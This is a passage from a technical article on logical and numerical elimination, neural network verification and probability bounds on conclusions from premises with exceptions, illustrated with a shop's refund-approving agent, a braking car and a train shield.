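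A SAT solver can check whether a premise is redundant. It searches for an assignment that satisfies the other premises and the negation of the one being tested. If there is none, the other premises entail the one being tested. By this test, "if f then e" would be redundant in the shop's list, because the first two refund premises entail it. The choice of derivation doesn't matter when premises are exact, but it does when they hold only mostly, because a conclusion can then fail wherever a premise in its derivation fails.

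### Forgetting, necessary conditions and sufficient conditions

Computer scientists call Boole's operation *forgetting*. Forgetting x in a set of premises keeps every consequence of them that does not mention x. *Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary* (Doherty and Szałas, 2023) adds a counterpart, *weak forgetting*, which joins the copies with "and" instead of "or". The result is true only when the original formula holds for both values of x.

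In their example, an industrial process must satisfy "low temperature or low pressure", and the temperature sensor breaks. Ordinary forgetting of the temperature leaves no requirement, because the temperature might be low at any pressure. Weak forgetting leaves "low pressure", which satisfies the original requirement at any temperature. An operator who wants to keep the process safe therefore needs weak forgetting.

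For the refund agent, forgetting d and e gives "not both f and p", but weak forgetting gives a formula that is always false, because a request that the agent flags but does not escalate breaks the second premise whatever the values of f and p. So facts about fraud and payment alone can never guarantee that all three premises hold.

The same two operations give sufficient and necessary conditions for a particular outcome A. A condition is *sufficient* for A under the premises if the premises and the condition together entail A. It is *necessary* if the premises and A together entail the condition. Among conditions that use only a chosen set of terms, the *weakest sufficient condition* is the sufficient condition that covers the most cases, and the *strongest necessary condition* is the necessary condition that covers the fewest. Doherty and Szałas obtain the strongest necessary condition by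 forgetting the other terms in "the premises hold and A", and the weakest sufficient condition by weakly forgetting them in "if the premises hold, then A".

Suppose the shop wants the weakest condition on f and d that guarantees "not p". It should examine the statement "if the premises hold, then not p", which is false only when the premises hold and p is true.

1. If p is true, the third premise requires e to be false.
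2. If e is false, the second premise requires d to be false.
3. If d is false, the first premise requires f to be false.

The statement can therefore fail only when f and d are both false, so "f or d" ensures that it holds. The premises guarantee that the agent does not pay a fraudulent or flagged request without approval, but they allow it to pay an honest, unflagged one without approval. The strongest necessary condition for p in the same terms is the negation of "f or d", which is "neither f nor d".

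If the premises hold, the agent flags every fraudulent request, so "f or d" and "d" cover the same requests. They differ when the agent misses a fraud. If the shop does not trust the first premise and removes it, the same calculation gives "d" alone, which is also easier to use because the shop can check d immediately but not f.

Weakest sufficient conditions can also explain an observation. *PIE* (Wernhard, 2019) describes a program that computes them. In one example, rain and a sprinkler each make the grass wet, and wet grass makes shoes wet. The program computes the weakest explanation of wet shoes that does not mention wetness, which is "it rained last night or the sprinkler was on". The shop could similarly look for the conditions under which its premises would explain an unapproved payment.

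### Ackermann's lemma and growing formulas

Boole's rule doubles the number of copies of the formula with each term it eliminates, so eliminating ten terms without simplifying along the way produces 1,024 copies. In 1935 the logician Wilhelm Ackermann published a shortcut that often avoids this doubling. It applies when the formula consists of "if A then x" and a remainder B, where A does not contain x and B contains x only in negated form. Replacing x with A throughout B and deleting "if A then x" then eliminates x.

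The first two refund premises fit this pattern, with "if f then d" as the first part and "not d, or e" as B. Replacing d with f in B gives "not f, or e", the same result as before, without a second copy.

The substitution works because B is easiest to satisfy when x is true as rarely as possible, and "if A then x" allows x to be false wherever A is false. So if any choice of x satisfies both parts, giving x the same truth value as A does too. The lemma also holds for "if x then A" when B contains x only without negation.

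Doherty and Szałas report that the lemma typically gives much shorter formulas than Boole's rule, though elimination is still exponential in the worst case. How much a formula grows depends partly on the form of the result. Suppose ten conditions each lead to escalation (e), escalation has ten effects, and each of these links is a separate clause. Eliminating e by resolution turns the 20 clauses into 100, one for each pair of a condition and an effect. Boole's rule gives the equivalent formula "none of the conditions holds, or all the effects do", which has only 20 terms. If a later step accepts only clauses, this formula has to be expanded into the 100 clauses.

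### From terms to predicates

So far each letter describes a single request. A rule against splitting large refunds concerns several requests, so stating it requires *predicates*, which stand for properties of objects and relations between them. The first refund premise becomes "for every request x, if x is fraudulent, x is flagged". Eliminating the predicate "flagged" means finding a formula without it that is true exactly when some choice of flagged requests would satisfy the premises. Logicians call this *second-order quantifier elimination*, because "some choice of flagged requests" ranges over sets of objects. The result should be a formula of *first-order logic*, in which "for every" and "there is" range only over objects.

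*Computing Witnesses Using the SCAN Algorithm* (Achammer, Hetzl and Schmidt, 2026) gives a small example. In the shop's terms, its premises are that a particular request *a* is flagged and that every flagged request is escalated. Eliminating "flagged" leaves "*a* is escalated". The premises imply nothing more that can be stated without "flagged", because whenever *a* is escalated, both premises hold if *a* is the only flagged request.

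Wernhard (2026) explains that elimination succeeds whenever the formula has no functions and its predicates express only properties of single objects. Relations can make it fail. Suppose two requests count as linked if they share a bank account, and take these premises:

- Request a is flagged.
- Any request linked to a flagged request is flagged.
- Request b is not flagged.

With "flagged" eliminated, the premises still imply that no chain of links, however long, leads from a to b. A first-order formula can exclude chains of any one fixed length, but no single first-order formula excludes chains of every length.

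Programs fail on such premises in different ways. The SCAN algorithm uses resolution and deletes each clause after deriving all the necessary conclusions from it. Here it would exclude longer and longer chains and never finish. The DLS algorithm, which rewrites formulas until Ackermann's lemma applies, would stop and report failure because the second premise has "flagged" on both sides of its conditional. Ackermann knew that elimination cannot always succeed in first-order logic, and he accepted infinite lists of formulas as results. Wernhard describes a later version of the lemma that allows the result to refer to the smallest set satisfying a rule. One formula can then describe every request connected to a by a chain of links.

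If a shop has a fixed list of requests, it is simpler to use a separate true-or-false term for each request, such as "request 1 is flagged", and apply Boole's rule as before. This always works in principle, but a thousand requests need a thousand terms for "flagged" alone and up to a million for "linked".

### Inconsistent premises

Premises are *inconsistent* when no case satisfies all of them. They then entail every statement, including "the agent never pays anyone" and its negation, so their conclusions are useless. Eliminating all the terms tests for inconsistency, because the result is "true" if the premises are consistent and "false" if they are not.

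A convention about wording can make premises inconsistent. In the puzzle about grocers, the first three premises imply that there are no industrious grocers. Carroll took "all A are B" to mean also that some A exist, and on that reading premise 3 contradicts the first two. Franz and Picard drop this requirement. On the material reading, "industrious grocers are all honest" is true because there are no industrious grocers, just as "if f then d" is true of every honest request.

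The three refund premises are consistent, but they can conflict with a record. Suppose the shop discovers that a request was fraudulent and that the agent paid it without approval. The statements f and p then form a *minimal conflicting set* with the three premises, which means that the five statements are inconsistent but removing any one leaves the rest consistent. If f and p are correct, at least one premise failed on this request. We cannot tell which one from the conflict alone, but we may be able to from the log. If the agent flagged the request and did not escalate it, then "if d then e" failed.

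In a longer list, a SAT solver can find a minimal conflicting set by deletion:

1. Remove one statement and test whether the rest are still inconsistent.
2. If they are, leave the statement out for good. If they are not, put it back.
3. Go on to the next statement until each has had one turn.

Each statement that the procedure put back was necessary for a conflict in a set that contained the final one, so it is necessary in the final set too. A list of 100 statements takes 100 tests. Each test is a satisfiability problem, so the procedure is practical whenever the solver is fast on the list.

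The order of the tests can change the outcome. For example, we can add the redundant premise "if f then e" to the five refund statements. If the solver first tests "if f then d" and "if d then e", it can leave out both and ends with "if f then e", "if e then not p", f and p. If it tests "if f then e" first, it ends with the original five. Both sets are minimal, although one is larger. To make the whole list consistent while keeping f and p, the shop has to break both conflicts. It can weaken "if e then not p", which occurs in both, or it can weaken "if f then e" and either "if f then d" or "if d then e".

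Forgetting a disputed term may not remove a conflict. In an example from Doherty and Szałas, an investor wants to build tennis courts and a swimming pool. A consultant believes that building either one also requires a squash court and a gym, that the squash court will need no loan, and that the gym will need one. Ordinary forgetting of "loan" would not resolve the conflict, whether applied to the investor's requirements or to the consultant's beliefs. The consultant's beliefs entail that there will be no tennis courts and no pool, and forgetting preserves this consequence because it does not mention a loan. If the investor instead forgets "loan" only in the belief about the squash court, that belief disappears and the remaining statements are consistent.

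## Numerical tolerances and errors that share a source

Boole's rule eliminates a term by making one copy of a formula for each value of the term, so it doesn't work for a distance, which has infinitely many possible values. *Fourier–Motzkin elimination* can eliminate a distance if the premises are linear inequalities, which only add quantities and multiply them by constants.

### Pairing lower and upper bounds

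To eliminate a quantity m:

1. Rewrite every inequality that contains m as a lower bound, L ≤ m, or an upper bound, m ≤ U, where L and U do not contain m.
2. For each pair of a lower and an upper bound, write down L ≤ U.
3. Delete the inequalities that contain m and keep the others.

If either bound in a pair is strict (< instead of ≤), the new inequality is strict too. Together, the new inequalities keep all the information about the remaining quantities, because if every lower bound is compatible with every upper bound, some value of m fits between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. Resolution pairs clauses in the same way.

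Suppose a car brakes whenever its estimated distance to an obstacle is at most 20 metres, and the estimate m is within 2 metres of the true distance t. To find out when the car is certain to brake, assume that it does not. The premises then give two lower bounds on m and one upper bound:

- 20 < m, because the car did not brake
- t − 2 ≤ m and m ≤ t + 2, because of the tolerance

Combining 20 < m with m ≤ t + 2 gives t > 18. Combining t − 2 ≤ m with m ≤ t + 2 gives t − 2 ≤ t + 2, which is always true. A car that does not brake is therefore more than 18 metres from the obstacle, so the car brakes whenever the true distance is at most 18 metres. This is the weakest sufficient condition for braking that involves only t, because at any greater distance the estimate could be above 20.

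If the car must brake at a true distance of 20 metres, its designer has to raise the threshold to 22. The refund agent needs a similar margin. Suppose it converts foreign currencies with an error of up to 1 euro and pays without approval only when the converted amount is at most 200 euros. It could then pay a refund worth 201 euros without approval. Lowering its threshold to 199 euros prevents this.

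### Tolerances along a chain

A filter may smooth the camera's estimate m into a value s, which differs from m by at most 0.5 metres, before the car's braking program receives it. Eliminating m from t − 2 ≤ m ≤ t + 2 and s − 0.5 ≤ m ≤ s + 0.5 leaves two informative inequalities, t − 2 ≤ s + 0.5 and s − 0.5 ≤ t + 2. Together they put s within 2.5 metres of t. If the program then rounds s by up to 0.1 metres, the total tolerance is 2.6 metres, and the car is certain to brake only when t is 17.4 metres or less.

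A chain of exact equalities, however long, makes its two ends exactly equal, but in a chain of approximate equalities the tolerances add up. Scaling a quantity also scales its tolerance. For example, dividing a distance by a speed of 10 metres per second turns an error of 2 metres into one of 0.2 seconds. The summed tolerance limits the total error however often errors occur and whether or not they are independent. A smaller limit requires a further premise, because all the errors could be at their largest in the same direction at once.

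Elimination can take a lot of computation when many inequalities share the same quantities. Ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds on one quantity produce 100 new inequalities. If those again divide evenly into lower and upper bounds on the next quantity, eliminating it gives 2,500, and a third step gives more than 1.5 million. In general, n inequalities can grow to 4(n/4)^(2^k) after k steps. Many are usually redundant, and a program can delete them as it goes. Linear programming is usually better for finding only the largest possible value of one quantity, because it maximises a linear expression under linear inequalities without listing all the intermediate ones.

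The method also assumes that quantities can take fractional values. From 0.4 ≤ n and n ≤ 0.6, it derives the true statement 0.4 ≤ 0.6, even though no whole number n satisfies both premises.

### Errors that cancel

A program can calculate ranges much faster with *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each quantity with its lowest and highest values. When one interval is subtracted from another, the lower end of the result is the first interval's lowest value minus the second's highest, and the upper end is the first's highest value minus the second's lowest. Here e stands for a numerical error between −2 and 2, not for escalation as before. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4 for e − e, although the value is always 0.

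This is the *dependency problem*. The interval gives the range of e but doesn't show that both occurrences refer to the same error, so the calculation replaces each e with its full range, as if the two errors could differ. The resulting interval always contains the true value, as −4 to 4 contains 0 here, but it may be too wide to be useful.

Suppose a camera adds the same error e, which is between −2 and 2 metres, to every distance, and two cars are 30 and 45 metres away. The estimates can range from 28 to 32 metres and from 43 to 47 metres, so interval arithmetic puts the gap between the cars anywhere from 11 to 19 metres. But the estimates are 30 + e and 45 + e, so subtracting them cancels e and gives exactly 15 metres.

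*Affine arithmetic* keeps such connections by writing each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which lies between −1 and 1. If the symbol for the camera error is ε, then e = 2ε and the estimates are 30 + 2ε and 45 + 2ε. The program subtracts the constants and the multiples separately before converting the result to a range. A quantity such as 5 + 2ε₁ − 3ε₂ ranges from 0 to 10, because the two symbol terms together add or subtract at most 5.

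Using one symbol for a shared uncertain quantity can settle a comparison that separate intervals leave open. Suppose the refund agent must check that a refund of 298 dollars is no larger than the purchase price of 300 dollars, after converting both at the same uncertain rate of 0.89 to 0.91 euros per dollar. The price is then 267 to 273 euros and the refund about 265 to 271 euros. These intervals overlap, so they do not show that the refund is smaller. But if r is the shared rate, the price exceeds the refund by 2r, which is at least 1.78 euros.

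Using one symbol is correct only if the errors are the same. If the agent converts the price at one day's rate and the refund at another's, each rate needs its own symbol, and the refund could exceed the price in euros. Two cameras with separate errors of up to 2 metres can give measurements of the same distance that differ by 4 metres. Affine arithmetic also loses information when symbols are multiplied, because it usually replaces their product with a new symbol that has no connection to the old ones. For instance, ε × ε is never negative, but a new symbol between −1 and 1 can be.

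### Bounds through a neural network

Dependency matters in a neural network because many units receive the same inputs. Most verified networks consist of weighted sums and *ReLU* units, which return their weighted sum h if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a small network that turns a signal x between −2 and 2 into a fraud score y:

- Unit a returns x if x is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- Unit b returns x − 1 if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.
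- The score is y = a − b.

The score is 0 when the signal x is negative, equals x when x is between 0 and 1, and is 1 when x is greater than 1. We want to prove that the score always lies between 0 and 1 without testing every x.

Interval arithmetic puts a between 0 and 2. The weighted sum for b lies between −3 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1. The score therefore lies between −1 and 2. This range is too wide, because the score could reach 2 only if a were at its maximum while b was zero, and a large signal raises both.

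Linear bounds keep x as a shared symbol. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, distinguish three cases for a ReLU unit whose weighted sum h lies between l and u. If u is at most 0, the output is 0. If l is at least 0, the output is h. Otherwise the unit is *unstable*, and its output lies between two straight lines:

αh ≤ output ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1. Both units in the example are unstable, and their upper bounds are a ≤ 1 + x/2 and b ≤ 1/2 + x/4. To bound the highest score, we combine the upper bound on a with the lower bound b ≥ (x − 1)/2, which uses α = 1/2. The x terms cancel, leaving y ≤ 1.5. To bound the lowest score, we combine a ≥ x/4 with the upper bound on b, which gives y ≥ −0.5. These substitutions eliminate a and b by pairing inequalities, as in the car example.

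The range from −0.5 to 1.5 is better than the interval result but still too wide, and no other choice of α improves it. We therefore split the inputs at x = 0:

- If x is between −2 and 0, both units return 0, so y = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 2, a equals x. The weighted sum of b now lies between −1 and 1, so b is at least x − 1 and at most x/2. This gives x/2 ≤ y ≤ 1.

The score lies between 0 and 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. The split helped with b as well as a, because a narrower range of inputs moves the two lines closer together.

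### Exact solvers

An exact solver uses no approximate lines. *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) writes a ReLU unit as a formula with two cases: either the output is 0 and the weighted sum is at most 0, or the output equals the weighted sum, which is at least 0. Choosing a case for every unit leaves only linear inequalities. The two units above give four combinations. One is impossible, since x cannot be both at most 0 and at least 1, and in the other three y equals 0, x or 1.

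With 30 unstable units there are more than a billion combinations, and Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Most leading programs therefore use *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds for the whole region, split it only if the bounds are inconclusive, and repeat this on each part. The verifier NeuralSAT also uses a technique from SAT solvers: when it finds that a combination of cases is impossible, it records the reason as a clause, which rules out other combinations that fail for the same reason.

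If the bounds are too wide to prove a property and a search finds no counterexample, the property may be true or false. With exact arithmetic, splitting will eventually decide any property of a ReLU network that is stated as linear bounds on its inputs and outputs, but this may take impractically long.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verification programs on problems that each consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It had also won the previous year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed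 seven programs and 16 sets of problems in the main track, compared with 24 sets in 2026.

The table gives the winner's results on seven of them.

| Property | Parameters in the network | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone controller is stable in a given region | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| A sentence classifier gives the required answer throughout a region | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
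| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft meets set requirements | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A small image transformer keeps its answer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| An aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear model | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| A network for small photographs keeps its answer | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| A network for large photographs keeps its answer | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

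A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every problem on the largest network (some of which changed only a single pixel) but left many unsettled on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Only two programs proved any stability property of the 275-parameter controller. Even so, the smallest language model in the study by Bortolotti and colleagues has 8 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as the largest network here.

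The task in each taxiing problem is to prove or refute that the network's output stays within a stated tolerance of a linear function of its inputs. A proof gives an engineer a linear premise about the network, which Fourier–Motzkin elimination can combine with other premises. Splitting can help a lot with these problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple program that searched for counterexamples and then calculated linear bounds without splitting, proved 14 of the 59 properties that hold. Over the whole track, it proved 544 properties and the winner proved 1,982, though part of this gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

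The sentence problems are the closest to the refund agent. They concern messages to chatbots, such as users asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers. For each original sentence, the researchers generated rewordings and found the smallest box containing the resulting points. A small network passed only if it gave the required answer everywhere in the box, and it failed in 662 of 1,080 problems. A point where the network fails may not correspond to any real sentence, and the box may miss rewordings that the researchers did not generate. A shop could verify a small fraud classifier this way, but the proof would not cover the language model that supplies the numbers.

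A rate can remain uncertain even on a fixed set of images if the verifier leaves some cases unsettled. One classifier in the competition labels 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. Using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds, its trainers proved that 66.04% of the images keep their correct label under any change of up to 2/255 of the range in each pixel value. The verifier timed out on another 6.58%. The share of images that keep their correct label is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%.

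### Wrong answers and borderline counterexamples

Verification programs can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, one for the competition's winner, and none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers of that set had removed most problems with counterexamples, so the set is a weak test for false proofs. In the longer term, the organisers want programs to output proofs that others can check.

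Counterexamples also need checking, and a tolerance in that check can change the property being tested. The fraud score above always stays below 1.00005, because its maximum is 1. But if a judge accepts counterexamples that miss the required output by up to 0.0001, then x = 1.5, with a score of 1, counts as a violation. One program could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the judge would have to accept both answers.

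Earlier competitions allowed such contradictions. In 2026 the organisers required the input of every counterexample to satisfy its limits exactly. A counterexample whose output missed its limits by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, because two programs can round the same calculation differently, but it no longer counted as evidence against a program that had proved the property.

### Inputs that lead to a given output

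A shop may also want to work backwards from an output, for instance to find which signals cause the agent to flag a request. The set of all inputs that lead to a chosen set of outputs is the *preimage* of those outputs. For a large network, the preimage can have too many pieces to list, so researchers approximate it with two simpler sets. They use an inner set, whose inputs all lead to the chosen outputs, and an outer set, which contains every input that leads to them.

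Linear bounds provide both sets, as *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) explains. Inputs whose lower bound meets the requirement belong to the inner set, and inputs whose upper bound meets it belong to the outer set. If the agent flags requests with a score of at least 0.75, the exact preimage in the small network is x ≥ 0.75. Choosing the lines for this purpose, we get

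3x/4 − 1/2 ≤ y ≤ 1 + x/2

The lower bound reaches 0.75 at x = 5/3 and the upper bound at x = −0.5. The agent therefore flags every request with a signal of at least 5/3 and none with a signal below −0.5. For signals in between, the bounds do not determine whether the agent flags the request. Splitting at x = 0 moves the outer limit from −0.5 to 0.75, which is exact, and the inner limit from 5/3 to 1.5. A second split at x = 1 makes the inner limit exact as well.

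Zhang and colleagues automate this process by repeatedly splitting on an input or on the sign of a unit's weighted sum. Their program can stop at any time and still return valid inner and outer sets, each made up of regions that do not overlap. The volumes of the two sets also give lower and upper bounds on the share of inputs with a property. In the example, the flagged signals make up between 8% and 63% of the range from −2 to 2 before any split, and between 12.5% and 31.25% after the first split. These are shares of requests only if the signals are spread evenly over that range, and other distributions require different weights.

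If a region W of inputs does not overlap the outer set for the unsafe outputs, then no input in W leads to an unsafe output. If W lies within the inner set for the safe outputs, then every input in W leads to a safe output. Dathathri and colleagues tried both approximations on a network with 20 ReLU units that assigns points in a square to one of four quadrants. The network was right on 99.65% of test points, but both approximations of the region it labels as the third quadrant revealed errors. The inner set extends into the fourth quadrant, so the network mislabels points there, and the outer set omits part of the third quadrant, so the network mislabels that part.

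Their method works backwards through the layers to avoid analysing the whole network at once. Simple intervals are often useless for this, because a ReLU unit turns every negative number into zero, so an output of zero could come from any sum of zero or less. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) avoids unbounded sets by using units that never give the same output for two different sums. Zhang and colleagues instead restrict the inputs to a bounded box from the start.

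### Proofs with bounds that improve over time

The tolerances in all these examples were known in advance. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let a system tighten them while it runs. In one of their examples, a train with a learned controller must stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. A *shield*, a program that overrides unsafe commands, lets the train accelerate only if it could accelerate until the next check and still stop in time.

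A train moving at speed v and slowing at a constant rate b stops in a distance of v²/(2b). Suppose it travels at 20 m/s, its brakes slow it by 1 m/s² on level track, and a downward slope never reduces this by more than 0.5 m/s². The braking rate is then at least 0.5 m/s², so the train can stop within 400 metres.

Measurements can improve this bound. Suppose the slope reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s² at the train's present position, and this reduction changes by at most 0.0005 m/s² per metre of track. Since the train can stop within 400 metres, the reduction over that distance is at most 0.1 + 400 × 0.0005 = 0.3 m/s². The braking rate is therefore at least 0.7 m/s², so the train can stop within 286 metres and the shield can let it run for longer before braking.

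An engineer uses a proof program to prove once that the shield is safe for all values of the bounds that are valid for the track. The train then inserts the latest values, so nobody has to redo the proof when a bound changes. Feng and colleagues require that any state the proof counts as safe stays safe when a bound is tightened. The proof still relies on assumptions, including a limit on how quickly the slope changes. A guarantee paired with an assumption it relies on is called a contract.

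A further proof derives bounds from measurements. If a measurement was taken 100 metres back, the slope's effect here is at most the measured value, plus 0.05 m/s² for the distance, plus an unknown measurement error. The train can average many such bounds so that random errors largely cancel. The average still has a small probability of being too low, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

In another version of the shield, the train's actual acceleration is θ times the commanded acceleration plus a constant φ that all the measurements share, and both θ and φ are unknown. If a command of 0 produces −0.1 m/s² and a command of 0.5 produces 0.3 m/s², subtracting the first reading from the second eliminates φ and gives θ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, apart from random error. The same subtraction would remove a constant offset in the sensor. Averaging does not remove such an offset, so if the sensor on the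 sloping track always read 0.1 m/s² too low, the bound on the slope's effect could stay too low no matter how many measurements the train took.

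## Bounds on a conclusion when premises have exceptions

If the three refund premises never failed, the agent would never pay a fraudulent request without approval. But they fail in 2%, 3% and 1% of all requests, so this conclusion can fail too. These rates set an upper limit on how often it does.

### Adding the exception rates

Suppose the agent pays a fraudulent request without approval. If all three premises held for that request, the conclusion would too, so at least one premise must be false for it. Every exception to the conclusion is therefore an exception to some premise. At most 2% + 3% + 1% = 6% of requests are exceptions to one or more premises, so "not both f and p" holds for at least 94% of requests.

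The same reasoning applies to every valid inference, so the exception rate of the conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' exception rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this rule to Patrick Suppes, who proved it in 1966, and presents it as the first main result in Ernest Adams's probability logic. Adams called the probability that a statement is false its *uncertainty*, so this is the *uncertainty-sum rule*.

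The three rates alone do not support a better bound than 94%, because the following mixture of requests has exactly those rates and reaches that bound.

| Share of requests | Fraudulent | Flagged | Escalated | Paid without approval | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | yes | no | no | yes | If f then d |
| 3% | yes | yes | no | yes | If d then e |
| 1% | yes | yes | yes | yes | If e then not p |
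| 94% | no | no | no | no | none |

Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* shows that the conclusion's exception rate can equal the sum of the premises' rates whenever the premises are consistent, their rates add up to at most 100%, and each premise is *essential*. A premise is essential if the conclusion does not follow without it, which means some possible case breaks both that premise and the conclusion while satisfying the other premises. We give each of these cases a share equal to the exception rate of the premise it breaks, and give the remaining share to a case that satisfies all the premises.

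A weaker conclusion does not have a better bound if every premise is still needed to derive it. "Not both f and p" is a much weaker statement than "all three premises hold", but the guarantee is 94% for both.

### Redundant premises

When a conclusion follows from more than one set of premises, the shop can use the set whose exception rates have the smallest sum. Suppose it also measures "if f then e" directly and finds exceptions in 4% of requests. This premise and "if e then not p", which has exceptions in 1% of requests, together entail the conclusion, so fraudulent payments make up at most 4% + 1% = 5% of requests. Adding the rates of all four premises would give a bound of 10%, which is correct but less useful.

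A refined version of the rule gives each premise a weight, which depends on the minimal sets of premises whose removal would break the inference. A premise's weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it, or 0 if none does. Here "if e then not p" has weight 1 and the other three premises have weight ½, so the bound is 1% + ½(2% + 3% + 4%) = 5.5%. This is looser than the 5% bound from the shorter derivation, so it is worth calculating both.

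Weights help more when the evidence overlaps. Suppose three reports are each false with a probability of 2%, and the conclusion is that at least two of them are true. Any two of the reports entail this, so the conclusion is false with a probability of at most 4%. Weighting all three reports equally gives a tighter bound. The conclusion is false only if at least two reports are false, and the three probabilities add up to 6%, so the probability that it is false is at most half of that, or 3%.

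Adams and Levine apply this to a survey in which 1,000 people say they are Democrats and each answer has a 2% chance of being false. The uncertainty-sum rule guarantees nothing about the claim that all 1,000 are Democrats. The claim that more than 900 are Democrats fails only if at least 100 answers are false. The expected number of false answers is 20, so the probability of that many is at most 20/100, or 20%. This bound is far higher than the probability would be if the errors were independent, but it holds however the errors are related.

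### Many premises and the lottery paradox

If every premise has an exception rate of 1%, the guarantee falls by one percentage point with each essential premise and reaches zero at 100 premises. For example, if an agent breaks each of a shop's 100 rules in 1% of requests, it could break a rule in every request. In general, if each premise has an exception rate of ε, the guarantee is zero once there are 1/ε essential premises.

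This worst case occurs in the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg described in the 1960s. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% probability of losing. Together, the statements "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on for every ticket entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Someone who accepts every statement with a probability of at least 99.9%, and everything that follows from accepted statements, would have to accept that no ticket wins while knowing that one does.

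The paradox shows that premises can all meet a fixed threshold while their conclusion falls below it. If the shop accepts any statement that holds in at least 97% of requests, it accepts all three refund premises, but their conclusion may hold in only 94%.

The guarantee disappears in the lottery because exactly one ticket wins each draw, so the exceptions never overlap. If an agent broke each of 100 rules independently in 1% of requests, it would break none of them in about 37% of requests. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but its conclusion is probable only under an assumption such as independence.

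### Shares of all requests and of fraudulent requests

The 94% bound applies to all requests, most of which may be honest. If only 1% of requests are fraudulent, the agent could pay every fraudulent request without approval, and "not both f and p" would still hold in 99% of requests.

In that case, "if f then d" could not have an exception rate of exactly 2%, because that premise fails only on fraudulent requests. But the uncertainty-sum rule requires only upper limits on the exception rates. An agent that flags none of the frauds, escalates none and pays them all stays within the limits of 2%, 3% and 1%.

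To find the share of fraudulent requests that the agent pays, we have to divide by the share of requests that are fraudulent:

P(p | f) ≤ 0.06 / P(f)

If half of all requests are fraudulent, the agent pays at most 12% of the fraudulent ones without approval. If a fifth are fraudulent, the limit is 30%, and if 6% or fewer are fraudulent, the agent could pay all of them without approval.

### Chaining conditional rates

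Measuring conditional rates may not solve this problem for the shop. Suppose the agent flags 98% of fraudulent requests, escalates 97% of flagged requests and withholds unapproved payment from 99% of escalated requests. Multiplying these rates suggests that it withholds unapproved payment from about 94% of fraudulent requests. But in the following set of 100,000 requests, all three rates are exactly right and the agent pays every fraudulent one.

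| Requests | Number | Paid without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, not flagged | 2 | 2 |
| Fraudulent, flagged, not escalated | 98 | 98 |
| Honest, flagged, not escalated | 202 | 0 |
| Honest, flagged, escalated | 9,700 | 97 |
| Honest, not flagged | 89,998 | 0 |

The agent flags 10,000 requests and escalates 97% of them, but fails to escalate the other 300. Almost all the flagged requests are honest, so the 97% rate mostly reflects how the agent handles honest customers, and the 300 failures can include every flagged fraud.

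Inferences in ordinary language can fail in the same way. In *The Logic of Conditionals*, Adams (1965) imagines an election in which Smith will retire if his rival Brown wins, and Brown will win if Smith dies before polling day. Chaining the two premises gives the absurd conclusion that Smith will retire if he dies. Both premises are reasonable, but the first is reasonable only because Smith would usually still be alive if Brown won.

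Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, prove that P(B | A) and P(C | B) put no limit on P(C | A). This holds even if both equal 1, because their theory allows probabilities conditional on events that have probability zero. If we only count real requests, two rates of exactly 100% do imply that P(C | A) is 100%, but if the second rate is even slightly lower, the two rates alone put no limit on P(C | A).

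A guarantee becomes possible once we know how common fraud is among the flagged requests. Let t be the share of fraudulent requests among those that are fraudulent, flagged or both. From the general formula of Gilio and colleagues, the agent escalates at least this share of fraudulent requests:

0.98 × 0.97 − 0.03 × (1 − t)/t

The ratio (1 − t)/t is the number of honest flagged requests for each fraudulent request. Each honest flagged request adds 0.03 to the number of escalation failures, and in the worst case those failures all involve frauds. If t is one half, the agent escalates at least 92% of the frauds, and if t is a tenth, at least 68%. If t is below about 3%, as in the table, where it is about 1%, the premises guarantee no escalations of frauds.

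Adding the chain's starting point as a premise also makes the chain valid. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) notes that C follows from "C given B", "B given A" and A. In the shop example, if nearly all requests are fraudulent, the agent escalates nearly all of them. That premise is false for the shop's real customers, but testers can make it true by using only fraudulent requests.

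### Measuring each step on the requests that remain

On such a test set, every flagged request is fraudulent, so t is 1 and the bound becomes a product. Suppose the testers start with 10,000 fraudulent requests:

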